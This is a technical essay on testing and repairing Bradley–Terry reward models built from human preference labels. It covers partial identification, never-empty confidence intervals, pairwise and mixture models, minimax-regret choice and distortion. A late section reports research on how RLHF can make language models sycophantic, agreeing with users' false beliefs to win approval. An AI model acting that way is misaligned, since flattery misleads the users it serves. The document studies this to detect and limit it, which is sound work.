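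*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the labeler thinks happened. In an early experiment described in the paper, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that a labeler made this mistake, the labeler's approval is still good evidence that they want the hand to grasp the ball. The paper represents beliefs as a list of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, and shows that the ambiguity disappears if the labeler's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. It is difficult to find out what labelers believe, and the paper's proposal to use AI models for this is untested.

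A developer could more easily test whether missing information matters by showing the complete record to a random group of labelers. In the installation example, 69% of labelers who see only the log prefer a hidden failure to a visible error, but only 27% of those who see the complete record would. This difference refutes the assumption that both groups judge the same thing, even though each group's choices fit Bradley–Terry.

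### A majority for a harmful option

Even if labelers see everything and always choose what is better for them, their choices may not show which response is better on average. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B, and each of them gains 1 from getting A instead of B. The other 40% lose either 1 or 5:

$$0.6\times1-0.4\times1=0.2,\qquad 0.6\times1-0.4\times5=-1.4 .$$

The choice shares are the same in both cases. Bradley–Terry fits them and gives A the higher reward, but in the second case A makes people worse off on average. Comparisons with other responses would not help if people never make mistakes, because errorless choices reveal only rankings.

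Noisy choices do not solve the problem either. If everyone gains 0.41 from A and follows Bradley–Terry, 60% of choices go to A. A gets the same share if 80% of people gain 1.1 from it and 20% lose 10, although the average is now a loss of 1.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen with any nonlinear link function. A curved link flattens for large differences, so someone who would lose 10 chooses almost exactly like someone who would lose 5.

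A choice share of 50% is just as ambiguous. It could mean that nobody cares which response they get, or that two equally large groups strongly prefer opposite responses. The average gain is zero in both cases, but a developer who wants to avoid serious harm to any group would treat the two cases differently.

Richer data can help. Besides the two comparisons per person discussed earlier, Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which, under additional assumptions, a developer can recover the distribution of preferences by asking people to choose the best of three responses. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strong their preferences are. But someone may answer slowly because the responses are long, or quickly because they are careless, so a developer would have to test the link between speed and strength of preference separately. To average gains and losses, the developer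 also has to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, because choices alone do not provide a common unit.

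## What to do after the test

### A set that is too small

Suppose again that a response's reward is its accuracy plus $\theta$ times its brevity. One group of labelers makes choices that put $\theta$ between 0.2 and 0.9, and another group's choices put it between 0.85 and 1.4. If everyone has the same $\theta$, it must lie between 0.85 and 0.9. This combined range is narrow only because the two groups' ranges barely overlap, but a developer who sees only the combined range may think that the labelers have revealed $\theta$ almost exactly. If the first group's $\theta$ is really 0.5 and the second's is 1.1, there is no shared $\theta$, and the combined range contains neither value. If the second group's range had started at 0.92, the combined range would have been empty, and a large enough sample would have exposed the mistake of assuming a shared $\theta$.

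The same thing can happen with one group. Molinari credits Ponomareva and Tamer (2011) with showing that a wrong straight-line model can look precise when the data give only an interval at each point. Suppose a developer wants to know how the share of labelers who truly prefer a response changes with its length. Because some labelers are undecided, the developer knows only that the share is between 30% and 50% with zero or two extra paragraphs, and between 50% and 70% with one. A straight line's middle value is the average of its two end values. The end values can be at most 50% and the middle value must be at least 50%, so only a flat line at 50% fits, although every interval is 20 points wide. If the middle interval moves up by one point, no line fits.

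A specification test offers little protection against a model that is only slightly wrong. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, cite a result by Andrews and Kwon that false models can give misleadingly narrow confidence sets in the same situations where tests have little power to reject them.

### Values that come closest to fitting

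One remedy is to estimate the pseudo-true set, which contains the parameter values that come closest to fitting and exists even if the model is false. Ordinary regression works this way, since the least-squares line is the best straight-line approximation to a curve.

Ponomareva and Tamer apply this idea to intervals. In the example, a researcher would fit a least-squares line to every combination of true shares that the three intervals allow. The slopes range from −10 to +10 percentage points per paragraph. This range looks far less precise than a slope of exactly zero, but it summarizes the data fairly and doesn't change when the middle interval moves up by a point. Kaido and White (2013) extended the approach to other models. They first estimate the set without the suspect assumption and then find the closest members of the assumed model. Molinari considers this conceptually valuable but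 hard to compute, and Kaido and White did not provide a method for confidence sets.

"Closest" can mean different things. Recall the two teams from the first section, where at most 60% of the first team and at least 65% of the second truly prefer A, so no common share fits. Andrews and Kwon loosen all the restrictions by the smallest amount that allows some value to fit, measuring the amount in standard errors. With a lower bound $\theta_L$ above an upper bound $\theta_U$, this gives

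$$\theta^*=\frac{\sigma_U\,\theta_L+\sigma_L\,\theta_U}{\sigma_L+\sigma_U},$$

where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_U$ are the standard errors of the two estimated bounds. If both teams supply equally many labels, $\theta^*$ is 63.5%.

Kaido and Molinari measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares $p$ and the shares $q$ that the model allows. For each candidate $\theta$, Artstein's inequality describes the set $\mathcal{Q}_\theta$ of allowed shares, and the method finds the member closest to the data. The pseudo-true set contains the candidates with the smallest remaining divergence:

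$$\Theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\Big],$$

where the expectation averages over the teams. For the two teams the answer is 64.0%. At this value the model predicts that 64% of the first team and 94% of the second choose A, while the observed figures are 60% and 95%.

None of these numbers is the share of either team that prefers A, and they also depend on how the developer collected the data. If the second team supplied nine times as many labels as the first, the Andrews–Kwon value would rise from 63.5% to 64.4%, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Kaido and Molinari reply that every model is an approximation, so researchers usually estimate pseudo-true values whether or not they acknowledge it. That is a good reason to use a method that remains valid when the model is false, but the compromise value still doesn't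 describe the labelers' actual preferences.

Their method uses the same steps whether or not the model is true, and its confidence set covers each pseudo-true value with at least the intended probability in large samples. It uses all the model's implications, so the researcher doesn't have to choose among inequalities, which avoids the contradictory outer sets described earlier. In their simulations, it ran 228 to 3,564 times faster than an established alternative. However, it requires the researcher to specify the distribution of at least some unobserved differences between people.

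### An interval that is never empty

For a single unknown with one lower and one upper bound, a much simpler method exists. Stoye (2021), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, gives this recipe for 95% confidence when the two bounds come from separate samples:

1. Subtract 1.64 standard errors from the lower bound and add 1.64 to the upper bound.
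2. Compute $\theta^*$ from the formula above, and add and subtract 1.96 of its own standard errors.
3. Report every value that lies in either interval.

Suppose the second group's lower bound for $\theta$ is 1.05, the first group's upper bound is still 0.9, and both have a standard error of 0.05. A conventional confidence interval keeps every value that violates neither bound by more than 1.95 standard errors. It runs from 0.95 to 1.00, about a quarter of the width of an ordinary confidence interval for either bound alone. The by-product test rejects only if this interval is empty, so it does not reject, although a direct comparison of the two bounds would, with a p-value of 0.02. Stoye's first step gives an even narrower interval, from 0.97 to 0.98, but the second step gives 0.91 to 1.04, which is therefore the interval reported. With these standard errors, the reported interval's width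 cannot fall below 0.14.

If the first group's bounds of 0.2 and 0.9 came from separate samples with the same standard errors, the second step would add nothing, and the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.98. When the model fits, ensuring that the interval is never empty adds little to its length, and Stoye finds that the new interval is often shorter than conventional ones. When the model fails, the interval covers $\theta^*$, and Stoye acknowledges that the practical relevance of that number may be unclear. A developer should therefore report the two bounds next to the interval, so that readers can see when the bounds have crossed.

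### The smallest relaxation that restores a fit

Masten and Poirier (2018) ask which assumptions would have to be relaxed to fit the data. In Molinari's account, the researcher gradually relaxes the doubtful assumptions to find the falsification frontier, the boundary between assumptions that the data contradict and those they do not. The researcher then reports the values that fit the data on this frontier.

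For the two teams, let $u$ be the largest permitted share of undecided labelers on the second team and $d$ the largest permitted difference between the teams' true shares. The second team's true share is at least $95\%-u$ and the first team's is at most 60%, so the model fits if

$$u+d\ge 35\text{ percentage points}.$$

The original assumptions were $u=30$ and $d=0$. The frontier runs from $u=35$, $d=0$ to $u=30$, $d=5$. At every point on the frontier, exactly 60% of the first team and between 60% and 65% of the second team truly prefer A. Raising the limit on undecided labelers in the first team would not help.

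This is more useful to a developer than a compromise value because it gives them something to check. For example, a "no preference" button would show whether 35% of the second team is plausibly undecided. But the reported values are precise only because the relaxation is as small as possible. On the frontier, no undecided labeler on the first team picked A and every undecided labeler on the second team did, which is hard to believe. If the limit for the second team rises to 40%, any common share between 55% and 60% fits. How the range grows beyond the frontier is therefore also worth reporting. Masten and Poirier's original proposal did not account for sampling error.

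### Three ways to repair a rejected model

If the data reject Bradley–Terry, a developer can look for a model that fits better. The table compares three candidates on sets of shares from earlier sections.

| Repair | A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 80% | A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 60% | A over B 80%, B over C 70%, C over A 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, unknown link | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
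| Mixture of labeler types | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Pairwise model without a single reward | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The least drastic repair is to estimate the link function along with the rest of the model. Kallus does this without training a separate reward model. For each of two responses to the same prompt, the method takes the log of the ratio of the new language model's probability to the starting model's. It uses the difference between the two log-ratios as a proxy for the difference in reward. DPO uses the same quantity but assumes that a logistic curve converts it into choice shares. For each candidate language model, one version of Kallus's method finds the increasing curve that best predicts the labels, then picks the candidate whose curve predicts them best. Another version estimates the curve by smoothing the labels, and a third relies only on ranking.

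Estimating the curve that relates differences in reward to choice shares would handle the labelers who toss a coin 30% of the time, because the curve could level off at 85%. This method still assumes that everyone has the same reward function, that choice shares depend only on differences in reward, and that the range of language models the developer searches includes the best one.

A mixture model gives each type of labeler its own reward function. It assumes that every type chooses consistently apart from noise, and that the same mix of types labels every pair. The developer can't identify the types just from the share of labelers who chose each option in a pair, and so needs repeated labels or rankings from the same people. Even with that data, someone has to decide how much each type's preferences should count.

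The third repair drops the requirement that one number per response explains the choices. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* gives each response a reward $r$ and a list of further numbers $v$, and sets

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}=r(A)-r(B)+v_A^{\top}Wv_B,$$

where the matrix $W$ makes the last term change sign when A and B swap places. That term can represent cycles. For shares of 70%, 70% and 60%, the rewards are 0.42, 0 and −0.42, and the cyclic term adds 0.43 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. An earlier model used only the cyclic term, but the paper proves that with a fixed number of dimensions such a model cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle.

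Without a single reward there is nothing to maximise, so training needs a different goal. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium, a language model that no rival beats more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%, the equilibrium returns A two sevenths of the time, B two sevenths and C three sevenths. Each response wins half the time against this mixture.

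This approach still assumes that each pair has a stable choice share that doesn't depend on the order of the responses. It also treats weak and strong preferences alike, because it counts only wins. With enough dimensions, the model can fit any pairwise shares strictly between 0% and 100%, so those shares can't refute it. The reason to use it is better prediction, and with a small Gemma model it gained 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models.

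### When a wrong model changes the decision

A developer doesn't always need to fix a model that the test rejects. With shares of 70%, 70% and 60%, the best Bradley–Terry fit still gives A the highest reward, and the Nash equilibrium would also return A every time, so a developer who only needs the best of the three options can keep the model.

At the other extreme, a fitted reward can reverse the direction of a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example in which a user holds a false belief. Two possible responses agree with the user and two correct the mistake. The language model writes the first agreeing response 10% of the time and the second 50%, and the two corrections 30% and 10%. The table shows how often labelers choose the agreeing response.

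| | Against the first correction | Against the second correction |
|---|---|---|
| First agreeing response | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| Second agreeing response | 35.6% | 98.0% |

Shapira and colleagues measure the labelers' bias by averaging the log-odds in favour of agreement, weighted by how often the language model writes each response. By this measure, labelers favour agreement (+0.316). But the best Bradley–Terry fit gives agreeing responses a lower average reward, by 0.066, so light training on this reward would make the language model agree slightly less often. If every preference in the example were reversed, the labelers would favour corrections, but the same training would make the model more sycophantic.

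The example proves that reversal is possible, but it is extreme. The average log-odds are positive only because of the 98% share. Agreeing responses win just 48% of these comparisons by choice share, so by that measure the labelers lean the same way as the fitted reward. The fit is also very poor, and its predictions miss these shares by 17 percentage points on average. The second agreeing response beats the second correction 98% of the time, the second correction beats the first 94.4% of the time, and the first correction beats the second agreeing response 64.4% of the time. These three shares sum to 2.57, far above the limit of 2 for any population of rankings, so even a small test of random utility would probably detect the problem. Reversals can also occur when labelers have consistent rankings, but the shares must then satisfy tighter limits.

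A result in the same paper helps a developer judge whether a reversal is a realistic danger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average amount by which Bradley–Terry misses the shares between agreeing and correcting responses, and suppose that all the true and predicted shares lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the labelers' average log-odds in favour of agreement exceed

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

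the fitted reward must favour agreement too. If the shares lie between 20% and 80% and the average miss is 3 points, the threshold is 0.19, about the log-odds of a 55% share. If some shares are as extreme as 2% or 98%, the same miss raises the threshold to 1.5, and the guarantee is of little use.

A developer can also look for the bias directly. Shapira and colleagues used questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Part of the gap in reward may reflect style, because the two kinds of response came from different instructions. The check is still more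 direct evidence about sycophancy than a p-value for Bradley–Terry.

Manski makes a similar complaint about hypothesis tests in medicine, which control the probability of an error but don't account for how much harm it would do.

### Choosing without knowing the reward function

If the model passes, many reward functions may still fit. The usual practice is to pick one of them and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest:

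$$\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the identified set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from option $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. In their simulation, a person cares about three kinds of object on a road, and the task is to estimate how much the person prefers one way of driving to another. Six pieces of feedback allow any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true answer was 0.39. An arbitrary reward function from the set could give an estimate of 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of 1.64.

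Suppose now that a developer has to choose a style of answer, and that $\theta$, the weight on brevity, lies between 0.2 and 0.9. A thorough answer scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, and a short one scores 6 for both. The short answer is better by $4\theta-2$, which ranges from −1.2 to 1.6. Standard decision theory offers several criteria:

- **Expected reward.** If the developer considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely, the short answer is better by 0.2 on average.
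- **Maximin.** The worst case for both answers is $\theta=0.2$, where the thorough answer is worth 8.4 and the short one 7.2. Maximin picks the thorough answer.
- **Minimax regret.** Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best option. It can reach 1.6 for the thorough answer and 1.2 for the short one, so the short answer is the better single choice. Giving the short answer 57% of the time does better still, with an average regret of at most 0.69.

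Manski favours minimax regret, and reward learning provides another argument for it. Comparisons never reveal the constant in a reward function, and maximin can depend on that constant. If the developer sets one answer's reward to zero under every $\theta$, maximin picks that answer, whether it is the thorough one or the short one. Regret uses only differences in reward, so the constant has no effect. The unit still matters. If the developer measures regret in points of brevity instead of accuracy, the best mixture gives the short answer only 23% of the time.

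Collecting more data may be better than using any of these criteria. The decision changes at $\theta=0.5$, so the developer could ask labelers to compare the two styles directly. Under this model, the majority's preference would determine the decision.

Every worst-case guarantee depends on the true reward function being in the set. A developer who trusted the combined range of 0.85 to 0.9 from the start of this section would see no risk in short answers. But each short answer would lose 1.2 for anyone in the first group with a $\theta$ of 0.2. Passing the test also doesn't rule out errors that choices cannot reveal, such as those made by labelers who see only part of an agent's work.

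### How much comparisons alone can cost

As the last section showed, the response that a majority prefers can have lower average utility than another response. Social choice researchers measure this loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest possible ratio of the best response's average utility to that of the response the method picks.

A bound on distortion requires some common scale. Suppose each person's utilities for A and B are non-negative and sum to 1, and a share $p$ of people, at least half, choose A without error. In the worst case, those people barely prefer A, so both responses are worth 0.5 to them, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 1 from B. The ratio is then

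$$\frac{p/2+(1-p)}{p/2}=\frac{2-p}{p}.$$

If 60% of people prefer A to B, B could still be 2.3 times as good as A on average, and if only a bare majority prefer A, B could be almost 3 times as good. If people choose among four responses and the developer records only their favourites, the best response could be worth up to nine times as much as the most popular one. These ratios have no upper limit if people's values aren't on a common scale.

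If people make errors, choice shares give some information about strength of preference. Suppose each person follows Bradley–Terry with their own rewards, and nobody gains or loses more than 5 from getting A instead of B. With a 60% share for A, the average gain could then be between −0.26 and 1.86. It is lowest when about 30% of people lose 5 and the rest gain 1.76. Once A's share exceeds about 63%, A must be better on average. If people could lose as much as 10, the share would have to exceed 74%. A developer who worries about serious harm to a minority should therefore require a larger majority, or ask people directly how much they would gain or lose.

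### Results and next steps

| Result | Justified next step |
|---|---|
| The test does not reject, but it had little power | Collect more labels per pair before relying on the model |
| The model fits, and every reward function in the set favours the same option | Choose that option |
| The model fits, but the reward functions in the set favour different options | Collect the comparison that would settle the choice, or minimise the largest regret |
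| The set is much smaller than the sets from separate groups | Report the groups separately, and use an interval that stays valid if the model is false |
| The set is empty because the groups' bounds conflict | Find the smallest relaxations that restore a fit, and check whether they are plausible |
| The data reject Bradley–Terry, but one reward with another link fits | Estimate the link, or keep Bradley–Terry if only the ranking matters |
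| The data reject every single-reward model, but random utility fits | Collect repeated labels from the same people, model their differences and decide how to weigh them |
| The data reject random utility | Check for order effects and for different people labeling different pairs, then consider a pairwise model |
| The data reject the model, but the predictions miss by little | Check whether the misfit changes the decision or a bias that matters, and keep the model if it does not |
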